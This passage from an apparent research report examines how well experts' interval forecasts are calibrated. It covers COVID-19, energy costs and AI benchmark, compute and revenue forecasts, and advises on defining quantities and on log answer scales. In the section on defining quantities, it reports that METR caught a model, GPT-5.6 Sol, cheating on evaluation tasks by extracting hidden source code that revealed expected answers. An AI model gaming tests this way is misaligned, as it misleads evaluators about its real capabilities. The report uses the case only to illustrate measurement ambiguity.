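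Cooke's data would allow something close to this. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains that the analyst chooses a uniform or log-uniform background for scoring how concentrated each expert's answers are, which amounts to treating the question as linear or logarithmic. The choice doesn't affect whether an answer is a hit, because taking the logarithm of the true value and both ends of the interval never moves the true value in or out of it. An analyst could therefore compare hit rates on linear and logarithmic questions directly. Cooke's 2025 analysis and Lin and Bier's earlier work on the collection compare experts, questions and panels, which is a different comparison. The results would need careful interpretation, since analysts probably treat a question as logarithmic when the experts' answers are far apart, and those are likely to be the questions the experts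 know least about.

In Cooke's results, whether a 90 percent interval contains the true value depends more on which expert gave it than on which question it answers. This counts against a large effect of span, because if most misses came from a few questions with very wide spans, experts on the same panel would tend to miss on the same questions. The argument applies only to differences within a panel. If all the questions for a panel on volcanic eruptions had wide spans and all those for a panel on air traffic had narrow ones, the effect of span would appear as a difference between the panels.

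Lin and Wang (2008), by contrast, found less variation between experts than between questions, and less than chance produced in the outcomes. But their measure compares how far the true value was from an expert's estimate with how far her own distribution implied it would be, so it reflects the size of a miss as well as whether there was one. A few questions with enormous errors would make the choice of question seem important on that measure but much less important in a count of hits. If that explains the disagreement, a quantity's span may affect how badly experts miss more than how often they miss.

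### Open-ended counts, percentages and rates

McKenzie and colleagues' experiment is a rough test, because it compared open-ended quantities with percentages, and a quantity with no upper limit doesn't necessarily have a wider span. An industry professional may know IBM's revenue to within a third, while a percentage could plausibly be 1 or 30. Experts' hit rate was almost the same on both kinds of quantity, and novices' was only slightly lower on the open-ended ones. Neither difference was close to the 41 points that a judge who always halves and doubles their best estimate would lose when the span widens from a factor of 2.5 each way to a factor of 10.

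Experts faced a harder test early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had to forecast a quantity that was growing exponentially. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians in April 2020. Each expert gave a best estimate and a range they believed had a 75 percent chance of containing the true value for four end-of-year quantities, two of them counts and two of them death rates per 1,000 infections.

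| Quantity, by the end of 2020 | True value | Experts' median estimate | Range around the median containing half of the estimates | Hit rate of 75 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 15,000 to 45,000 | 36% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 0.3 to 7.7 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 5 to 15 | 42% |
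| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 5 to 14 | 57% |

The spread of the experts' own estimates is evidence against a span effect, even though the pooled hit rate was lower for the two counts (38 percent) than for the two rates (49 percent), as a span effect would produce. The range containing half of the experts' estimates has a width ratio of about 25 for infections and about 3 for the other three questions. If span were driving the hit rate, infections should have had by far the lowest of the four, but their hit rate was slightly higher than the one for deaths.

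Disagreement between experts is only a stand-in for span. The four outcomes were also not independent. All 208 intervals for the counts were checked against two numbers, and the same second wave of infections raised both. Recchia and colleagues also had to estimate the number of infections, by dividing deaths by another team's estimate of the UK death rate. An error in that estimate would change the "true" answer to two of the four questions. With so few outcomes, the 11-point gap between counts and rates could easily have been reversed.

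Laypeople in the same survey were much less accurate. Their typical error was a factor of 26 on infections, 9 on the worldwide death rate and about 4 on UK deaths. Their hit rates on those three questions were 8, 10 and 10 percent, almost the same even though the typical errors differed more than sixfold.

The pandemic is more useful for illustrating compounding. Recchia and colleagues describe McAndrew and Reich's survey of 18 infectious disease modellers on 16 and 17 March 2020. The experts' combined 80 percent interval for reported US cases by 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and the true figure was 33,404. Their interval for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500. The true figure was 139,061, above the highest value that 15 of the 18 had considered. Reported cases had quadrupled between those dates.

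The modellers widened their range for the later date, from a width ratio of 3.4 to one of 7.8. The second date was a little over twice as far away as the first, so if their uncertainty was mainly about a growth rate that would persist, the ratio should have risen to about 16. An increase to 7.8 is closer to what would be right if days of faster and slower growth cancelled out. This is one case, and the first interval was already too narrow, but it is what we would expect if people underestimate how uncertainty compounds. Such forecasts can fail quickly. When a survey in mid-March 2020 asked German laypeople how many people in the country would have died of COVID-19 by the end of the year, the actual toll passed their median estimate 16 days later.

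The American modellers did better on the longest-range and apparently hardest question. Their combined 80 percent interval for US deaths in 2020 was 195,000 to 1.2 million, a width ratio of about 6, and it contained the true figure of 379,705. They presumably saw that a nine-month forecast needed a wide range, and may have been less aware of how far cases could move in a week.

### Energy costs and energy demand

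Technology forecasters face a slower version of the same problem, because costs can keep falling by a steady percentage for decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that retrospective reviews often find such forecasts seriously overconfident. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked experts' ranges for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies alongside ranges from simple statistical models. Some models extrapolated the past fall in cost over time, and others extrapolated the relation between cost and the amount of the technology already installed.

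The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. This helps to distinguish overprecision from difficulty, because the models should also have failed if the costs had been impossible to forecast. Past data were evidently sufficient to estimate how wide the ranges should be, but the experts made theirs narrower. Experts' ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'.

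Yet these results are weak evidence about the effect of span. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the comparison covered only a few related technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the climate research centre CMCC. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts of both experts and models were above the actual cost, so the experts' ranges missed partly because they were centred too high. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would have caused errors in the forecasts for every technology at once.

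Wind power shows that experts can miss badly even on a quantity that doesn't span orders of magnitude. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted in 2015, because costs had since fallen much faster than expected. A factor of 2 is less than a third of an order of magnitude. Even in the newer forecasts' low-cost case, described in Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*, costs fall by 54 to 64 percent by 2050, a factor of between 2 and 3, and experts gave only a 10 percent chance that they would fall further.

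The clearest evidence against an effect of horizon comes from older forecasts of energy demand. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, discuss nearly 400 official US projections of 1990 demand, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987, each with a reference, low and high value. To make the errors comparable, the analysts divided each one by the distance from the reference value to the low or high value, whichever was on the same side as the outcome. A scaled error of 1 means the outcome fell exactly on the boundary of the range, and a scaled error of 3 means it fell three times as far from the reference value.

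These relative errors had the same distribution for every year of forecast and every kind of energy. The 1987 projections were generally more accurate than the 1983 ones, but their ranges were also narrower. The ranges were too narrow by roughly the same proportion at three years as at seven, like those of the second judge in the table at the start of this section. The forecasts didn't state what probability the ranges were meant to contain, so the analysts assumed 68 percent, which affects how overprecise the forecasters look overall but not the comparison between years. The larger limitation is that the result may not carry over to AI, because national energy demand doesn't grow tenfold in seven years.

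Hammitt and Shlyakhter also model overprecision that varies from case to case. Their measure, t, is the ratio of the proper standard deviation to the stated one, so t = 1 means no overprecision. They assume that t never falls below 1 and that a parameter u sets how far it spreads upwards. If u is 0, the errors follow a normal distribution and about 5 percent of them exceed two stated standard deviations. That share rises to about 25 percent if u is 1 and almost half if u is 3. In their terms, the judge who always allows a factor of 2 has a t of 1.3 when the proper factor is 2.5 and a t of 3.3 when it is 10.

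A value of about 1 fits measurements in physics and environmental science, and about 3 fits projections of population and energy use. Projections are further from calibration than measurements, but the two differ in much more than span. Physicists have also often been overprecise about quantities with almost no span. Henrion and Fischhoff found that 10 to 40 percent of new measurements of constants such as the speed of light were more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old ones, compared with an expected 2 percent.

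### What tends to change along with the span

Quantities with a wide span are usually harder to estimate in other ways too, since they often concern new things that experts know little about. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), a study of how geothermal costs fall as the industry grows, notes that experts do poorly when asked for costs directly, especially the costs of new technologies. It describes an alternative in which experts rate traits they can observe, such as how complex a design is, and analysts use data from older technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of cost reduction. If this works better, part of the problem is asking people for numbers they have no experience producing.

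Unfamiliar units could have a similar effect. The students who answered McKenzie and colleagues' questions about information technology may have struggled with the size of the numbers, regardless of their span. An experimenter could separate the effects of size and span by asking half the participants how many people in the UK would catch COVID-19 and the other half how many in every 1,000 would. Dividing by a known population changes 6.4 million into about 95 per 1,000 without changing the span. If the second group had a higher hit rate, the cause would be the size of the numbers.

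Bias in one direction can also look like an effect of span. If 90 percent intervals have the right width, a factor of 5 each way, but are centred on values three times too low, they contain the truth only about 70 percent of the time. A forecaster who expects linear growth when growth is exponential will produce intervals like these, and they will fall further below the truth the further ahead she looks. British experts' estimates of COVID-19 deaths were too low, but forecasters of the 2014 Ebola outbreak made the opposite mistake. Only 37 percent of published Ebola forecasts were within 50 percent of the actual death toll, and four of the seven "best case" forecasts were still too pessimistic. An analyst therefore can't correct for the problem by shifting every epidemic forecast upwards.

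An analyst has to judge how widely a quantity could range before seeing how the experts did, for instance from how much similar quantities varied in the past. If she labels questions as wide-spanning because the experts turned out to be far from the truth, the wide group is bound to contain more misses, even if span has no effect on how well experts set their intervals.

None of the studies described here varied how many orders of magnitude a quantity spans while keeping difficulty, units, horizon and direction the same. The closest experiment is in Haran's dissertation, where participants gave a probability for each of a set of ranges covering all possible values. Haran varied the number of ranges and how much of the scale they covered, which changed the response format rather than the quantity being estimated.

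The evidence that intervals do worse on quantities spanning orders of magnitude is therefore weak. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to people with certain habits, and the American COVID-19 forecasts are the best evidence that experts have one of those habits. Where hit rates can be compared, they were lower for open-ended quantities than for percentages or rates by 1 percentage point among McKenzie and colleagues' experts, 5 among their novices and 11 among the British COVID-19 experts. These gaps are small compared with the overall shortfall, since 90 percent intervals commonly have hit rates 40 to 50 points too low on quantities of every kind. It is reasonable to expect an expert's interval for training compute in 2028 to be too narrow, but not to assume that her hit rate on such quantities will be much lower than on other questions in her field.

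A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could show every participant the same number of past values from an invented series, in the same unit, and ask for a 90 percent interval for the next one. The values would typically differ by a factor of 1.5 for half of the participants and by a factor of 30 for the rest. The two groups should do equally well if people rely on the range of the values they have seen, but the second group should do much worse if people use a habitual width. An analyst who is already running an elicitation can learn something similar by including calibration questions with both wide and narrow spans, as long as she classifies them before seeing the answers.

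## How interval forecasts of AI quantities have fared

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasters' ranges for AI benchmark scores, computing costs and revenue. Many of the outcomes are now known, so some of the data needed to test the ranges already exists. Most of the forecasts were too low, but that does not show that the ranges were too narrow, and the ranges in the one survey with published hit rates did surprisingly well.

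### Ranges that had to miss

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), Carlini asked readers of his website roughly 30 questions about 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions. The rest were about quantities such as the valuation of AI labs, the cost of training and AI's share of US electricity, and for each one readers gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer.

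Three months later, *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) analysed the answers without waiting for the outcomes. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. At most half of the readers' ranges can contain the true figure, whatever it turns out to be, even though anyone could have been certain of including it by answering "0 to 100".

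An analyst can find this kind of ceiling by counting how many ranges cover each point on the scale. If 100 people answer and no point lies inside more than 50 of their ranges, the group can't score more than 50 hits. The count doesn't depend on the outcome, so a low ceiling can't be explained by an outcome that surprised people in one direction. It arises when people disagree and few of them give ranges wide enough to include the others' estimates.

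Calibrated people sometimes miss together, so a low ceiling on one question doesn't prove that a group is overprecise, but a calibrated group can't have low ceilings often. If 90 percent ranges miss 10 percent of the time on average, half of them can miss together on at most one question in five, since any more would push the average above 10 percent. Carlini says the overconfidence was consistent across all his questions, though he doesn't claim that the ceiling was as low as half on each one.

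On the programming question, Carlini noted in February 2025 that o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, probably scored above 90 percent. If an off-the-shelf system has scored that high, every range with a top end below 90 percent has missed, because later systems can only raise the best result. Carlini promised to email readers about their forecasts each January from 2026 to 2030, but no public grading of the full set appears to exist.

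Anyone could take part and answer as few questions as they liked, so Carlini's results are better evidence about people interested in AI than about specialists in, say, electricity demand. He also capped one scale at $3 trillion, so readers who thought the figure might be higher had to give a narrower range than they believed.

### Benchmark contests from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, and his group commissioned an earlier forecasting contest that also limited what people could answer. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each of four benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

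For the first year, the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the actual best was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the best was about 68 percent. Both outcomes fell in the far upper tail of the forecast. The other two benchmarks tested video recognition and resistance to deliberately misleading images. Video recognition improved faster than expected and resistance more slowly, but the forecasters had given both outcomes some probability.

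Chance played a large part in the size of the MATH error. Researchers published the 50.3 percent result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the outcome would have been about 7 percent, and the forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind's software also limited the standard deviation of some forecasts, so people could not always make their distributions as wide as they wanted. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a 40 percent chance that a wider MMLU forecast would have put the outcome inside his 90 percent interval. The limit mattered less for MATH, where he thought it 90 percent likely that the score would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a team called Samotsvety to forecast the MATH score for 2026, using software without the limit. The 2022 score of 50.3 percent was near their 75th percentile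 for 2026, so it would presumably have been much further into the tail of a forecast for 2022.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites these contests as evidence that AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in general forecasting) both underestimated progress. The evidence about experts is weaker than this suggests, because the 2021 contest did not collect separate forecasts from machine learning researchers. Steinhardt believed they would have done even worse, but he based this largely on informal conversations and his own expectations.

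Steinhardt registered his own distributions in July 2022. A year later, the MATH score fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU score at his 66th. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, did about equally well. The MATH score was within the Hypermind forecasters' distribution this time, but the MMLU score was again far outside their distribution. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt describes himself and Metaculus as well calibrated, but two questions are too few to show that.

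### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger exercise, in which 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the near-term questions had outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts assigned to four AI outcomes.

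| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, the superforecasters by more. But these results do not show that either group's pooled ranges were much too narrow. If the 9.3 percent for MATH is the probability the superforecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, the outcome fell at their 91st percentile, inside their pooled 90 percent range, which runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. On the same reading, the superforecasters' ranges included the outcomes on all three benchmarks and missed only the Olympiad result, while the domain experts' ranges included all four. Every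 outcome fell on the same side of the median, which is a sign of directional error.

Individual forecasters may have done worse than their groups. If the 9.3 percent is an average, everyone in the group could have given about 9 percent, or a few people could have thought the outcome likely while most gave it almost no chance. In the second case, most of the individual 90 percent ranges would have missed the outcome. The institute's summary does not give the share of individual ranges, from 5th to 95th percentile, that contained the outcomes.

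The superforecasters' first attempt at the MATH question shows how outdated information can make forecasts look overprecise. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was a score of 55 percent, but the best score reached 69.6 percent in June 2023. They had not allowed for Minerva, the model that had just raised the record from about 7 to 50 percent, and some may not have known about it. They gave higher figures in the final round. A forecaster starting from the old record would have needed an extremely wide range to include 69.6 percent, but a fairly ordinary range would have been enough for one who knew the new record.

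### Computing costs and carbon capture

The tournament also asked about quantities with no upper limit, and old data was again part of the problem. One question asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Some teams had argued that the largest training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets.

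The forecasters' ranges for later growth were also low. From their forecasts for 2024 and 2050, Hadshar derived a 90 percent range for annual spending growth of 6.4 to 11 percent for superforecasters and 5.7 to 19.5 percent for experts. Epoch AI's 80 percent range, extrapolated from past growth, was 34 to 91 percent. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11 percent a year and less than two and a half years at 34 percent. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet. But the ranges don't overlap, so at least one side has left out possibilities the other considers likely.

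Hadshar built the tournament's ranges from the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles. A range pooled this way does not necessarily widen when forecasters disagree. Suppose five people give medians of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, each with a range whose high end is three times its low end. Together their ranges run from about 6 to 1,700, but the pooled range is just the middle person's, 58 to 173. When the outcome falls outside a pooled range, some of the forecasters may still have considered it.

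A range for the price of computing failed within a year of the tournament. The superforecasters' pooled 90 percent range for the end of 2024 ran from 3.6 x 10^17 to 1.5 x 10^18 operations per dollar, so the top was about 4 times the bottom. Hadshar points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the current value was already outside this range. Some forecasters had relied on outdated prices, and so predicted that the cheapest computing in future would cost more than it already did. Either a wider range or a check of the current price would have helped them.

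Forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction and were too optimistic. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that direct air capture plants would remove in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and domain experts' was 0.60 million. These were 32 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million. Both groups also underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters predicted $4.50 a kilogram and domain experts $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The tournament's participants were evidently not pessimistic about new technology in general.

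The carbon capture result also complicates the idea that experts should always think in ratios. A superforecaster who allowed a factor of ten either side of 0.32 million tonnes would have given a range of 0.032 to 3.2 million and missed the outcome. A range of 0.32 million plus or minus 0.31 million would have just included it, because the outcome was close to zero. A range symmetric on a log scale would have needed a factor of 32 each way to include it, which is a width ratio of about 1,000. The institute's summary gives medians for this question but no percentiles, so it doesn't show how many forecasters went that low.

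### Forecasts for 2025

More direct evidence comes from a survey in which the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 respondents, most of whom came through social media and the website's newsletter. About three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually confident of fast progress.

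Respondents could add an 80 percent interval to each forecast. The starting values in the table include o3's results where o3 had set a new record.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80 percent intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
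| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

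Together, about 700 of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, a hit rate of 77 or 78 percent. That is close to the stated 80 percent and much better than the hit rates of around half that psychologists usually find. (The OSWorld figure may be slightly too high, since Epoch AI later revised the outcome upwards from 66.3 percent and does not say whether it recounted the intervals.)

Several features of the survey made a high hit rate easier to reach. Giving an interval was optional, and fewer than 40 percent of those who answered each question gave a valid one. Those who did may have thought harder about their answers. The forecasts covered only about a year, and the survey supplied current figures. Respondents were asked for 80 percent intervals rather than 90 percent ones, and people tend to give similar ranges for either.

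Benchmark scores are also easier to bound, because the questions asked for the best score any system had reached, which can't fall, and a percentage can't exceed 100. Once forecasters knew o3's result on SWE-bench Verified, they knew the outcome would lie between 71.7 and 100, a width ratio of only 1.4. Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent of the intervals contained the outcome. The ceiling helps less when the best score is close to zero, as it was in 2021 on MATH, where the score could still grow more than tenfold.

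Results on individual benchmarks help distinguish ranges that were too narrow from forecasts that erred in a shared direction. On FrontierMath, nearly a quarter of forecasters' ranges didn't include the true value. A shared tendency to guess too low can't explain these misses, because individual forecasts were scattered around the true value and their median was almost exactly right. On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low. Some respondents expected AI companies to hold back high scores on a security test, because publishing them might attract scrutiny. Forecasters who share a wrong assumption like this will miss in the same direction, even if their ranges are reasonably wide.

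Revenue, the only amount of money in the survey, had the lowest hit rate. The median forecast was about half the actual figure. Some of the error may have come from the question, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. If forecasters multiplied up from the number they saw, the higher starting value would have removed nearly half of the error on a log scale. The rest would have come from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, faster than most of them expected.

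The median forecast for public concern was 3.2 times too high, while the median for revenue was 1.9 times too low. Yet 73 percent of intervals included the outcome on public concern, compared with 58 percent for revenue. Including the public concern outcome required a low end below a third of the median forecast, while including the revenue outcome required a high end of at least $30.4 billion, nearly double the median. Thinking in plus-or-minus terms rather than ratios would produce this pattern, but with only one question of each kind, it could easily be a coincidence.

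The revenue error extended beyond people who were pessimistic about AI. One participant in the same survey reported on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI's future, that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers another open-ended quantity, the length of software task that AI systems can complete half the time. The blogger's mid-January forecast of this length for 2026 already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

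A panel of selected experts would be a better test than a survey open to anyone. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys regularly. The institute does not appear to have published the share of resolved outcomes that fell between the experts' 5th and 95th percentiles. Until it does, nobody can tell whether the panel's 90 percent intervals are too narrow, even if its median forecasts turn out to be too low.

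An analyst could not check every percentage from the panel in this way, because some are not probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, objected that its report presented some answers about future scenarios as probabilities although the survey had not asked for probabilities, and the institute changed the wording.

### Misses that share a cause

Like the temperature forecasts for Pittsburgh and Washington, the 906 intervals in the 2025 survey share only a few outcomes, in this case seven, so they are weaker evidence than 906 independent forecasts would be. If the intervals were independent, the overall hit rate would have a margin of error of less than 3 percentage points. Treating each question as one observation gives an average hit rate of 77 percent, but the seven rates vary so much that the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from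 about 67 to 87 percent. Even that range assumes the seven outcomes were unrelated.

Results on different benchmarks were somewhat related, because one advance can raise many scores at once. When OpenAI announced o3, the record rose from 55 to about 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified and from 2 to about 24 percent on FrontierMath. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast was well below the eventual outcome before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards.

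A calibrated expert is much more likely to miss many intervals at once when the outcomes share a cause. Suppose she gives ten 90 percent intervals for AI outcomes in a single year. If the outcomes are independent, her chance of missing at least five is about 1 in 600. Now suppose that in one year out of ten, AI advances so quickly that each interval has a 55 percent chance of missing, and that in the other nine years the chance is 5 percent. She is still calibrated, because she misses 10 percent of the time in the long run, but her chance of at least five misses in a given year rises to about 1 in 14.

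Five misses in ten after a fast year are therefore weaker evidence that the expert is overprecise than they appear. For the same reason, a run of hits in a quiet year is weak evidence about her calibration. In nine years out of ten, the model's calibrated expert misses only 5 percent of the time, so her ranges would usually look too wide.

Different studies can also count the same surprise twice. Steinhardt's contests and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament both asked about MATH and MMLU, and forecasts in both missed Minerva's jump on MATH. The tournament's participants also influenced one another, so their final forecasts were not independent. The experts' initial forecasts of training costs were much higher than the superforecasters', but the experts lowered them after discussion, which seems to have moved them further from the truth.

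Raising every AI forecast for 2025 by a fixed proportion, to correct for the low forecasts of 2021 and 2022, would have improved the median forecasts for Cybench and revenue but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, which were already too high.

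## Defining the quantity and choosing a logarithmic or linear answer scale

An interval can miss because the analyst checks it against a different quantity from the one the expert had in mind. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced a similar ambiguity when measuring a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. It caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives over 270.

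The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model on the same tasks. Statistical uncertainty adds to this spread. METR's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours under its usual rule, and from 13 to 11,400 hours if it discards the attempts in which the model cheated. The second interval is so wide because discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

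Suppose a forecaster had said that Sol's time horizon would be between 8 and 40 hours. Her range would contain the figure under METR's usual rule but not under either of the others. Suppose instead that she thought METR equally likely to count cheating as failure or as success, and was 90 percent sure of the figure under each rule to within a factor of 2. Her 90 percent interval should then run from about 7 to 460 hours, with the upper end about 70 times the lower. If she knew the rule, the upper end would be only 4 times the lower, so the analyst would learn nothing about AI from the extra width.

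"AI's share of GDP" is vaguer still, because it could mean at least three things:

- The AI sector's value added is what AI companies sell minus what they buy from other firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, roughly 0.025 percent of world GDP, and their value added must have been lower.
- Spending on AI includes the data centres and chips. Capital spending alone is close to 1 percent.
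- Output made with AI includes any work in which someone used it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* takes 4.1 percent as the share of American work hours that generative AI assisted in November 2024, the midpoint of an estimate of 1.6 to 6.6 percent.

The largest of these figures is about 160 times the smallest. They cover different years and places, and hours are only a rough guide to output, but those differences are small compared with a factor of 160. An expert's interval of 0.5 to 20 percent for some future year may therefore be good under one definition and far off under another.

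Experts can still misread the question after one of the three is chosen. The panel asked about private investment in AI using a published series that stood at $130 billion in 2024. That series may not fully cover data centres, chips, government funding or the internal research of large companies, so someone who answered with data centres in mind would give a figure several times too high. People also confuse a share of GDP with a share of its growth. Two estimates by the economist Jason Furman could be mistaken for shares of GDP. He estimates that categories related to AI accounted for 92 percent of the increase in American demand in the first half of 2025, but he puts the AI boom's contribution to GDP growth at only about half, after allowing for its effects on the rest of the economy.

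### Writing a question that has one answer

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses expert judgement when it lacks data. Its *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2020) makes defining the problem the first step of an elicitation. For a time horizon, a well-defined question might ask for "METR's estimate for the best publicly available model on 31 December 2028, with cheating counted as failure". It should also specify what happens if METR has changed its method by then, or publishes a figure that it calls unreliable.

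Elicitation guides often recommend asking about things that someone could observe, and *Review of SEE guidelines* lists five that do. AI companies' reported revenue meets this standard better than "the economic impact of AI". Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, strongly encourage a dry run, in which one or two people from the field read the questions and point out anything ambiguous. Those people can't join the panel if they helped prepare the calibration questions.

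Hanea and Nane also warn against asking for a quantity in a form the experts don't normally use. An expert who thinks in terms of a ratio will struggle if the analyst asks for its inverse. Someone who studies the price of computing in dollars per operation would have to invert every number to answer in operations per dollar, and the low end of her range would become the high end.

Sometimes nobody can settle the definition in advance, for example because a statistical agency hasn't decided how it will count AI. The analyst can then ask the expert how likely each definition is and get a separate interval for each. SHELF, a collection of elicitation methods and software from the University of Sheffield, includes a general version of this. The expert gives probabilities for a set of cases, then a distribution for the quantity in each case, and the software combines them. The combined distribution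 can have two or more peaks, as the forecaster's beliefs about Sol would.

### Four ways to ask for an answer on a log scale

After defining the quantity, the analyst has to decide how experts will express their answers. The table shows the same 90 percent interval for the largest training run of 2028 in four forms, assuming that the largest known run today used 5 x 10^26 operations.

| Form of the answer | Low end | High end |
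|---|---|---|
| Position on a slider marked in powers of ten | the 10^28 mark | the 10^29 mark |
| Exponent ("10 to what power?") | 28 | 29 |
| Multiple of today's value | 20 times | 200 times |
| Doublings from today's value | 4.3 | 7.6 |

These are mathematically equivalent, but people make different mistakes with each. Exponents are natural for AI researchers thinking about compute, but hardly anyone thinks of $30 billion as 10^10.5 dollars. Rounding to the nearest whole exponent can also change an answer by a factor of up to 3.2, compared with at most 1.4 for rounding to the nearest whole doubling.

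Doublings make it easy to compare a forecast with a trend. If 2028 ends 30 months from now, the low end requires a doubling about every seven months and the high end one about every four. The historical rate of fivefold growth a year is a doubling about every five months. An expert who sees those three numbers side by side may want to change her interval.

Answers given as multiples or doublings depend on the starting value, which can be wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* told its experts that AI assisted 2 percent of work hours. That figure came from an early version of a study, and a later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 percent. The median forecast for 2030 was 18 percent, which is 9 times the first figure but 4.4 times the second. If the experts had answered "9 times today's value", the correction would have raised their forecast to 37 percent. It is safer to record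 the starting value with each answer, convert the answer to plain units, and ask the expert whether she accepts the result.

### What the log scale changes

On a 100-millimetre slider with a linear scale from zero to 10^30 operations, all values below 10^28 fit into the first millimetre and all values below 10^29 into the first ten. If an expert's interval is 10^28 to 10^29, it takes up only 9 millimetres, and the 90 millimetres above it are for values she thinks very unlikely. If the slider is logarithmic and starts at 10^26, each power of ten gets 25 millimetres.

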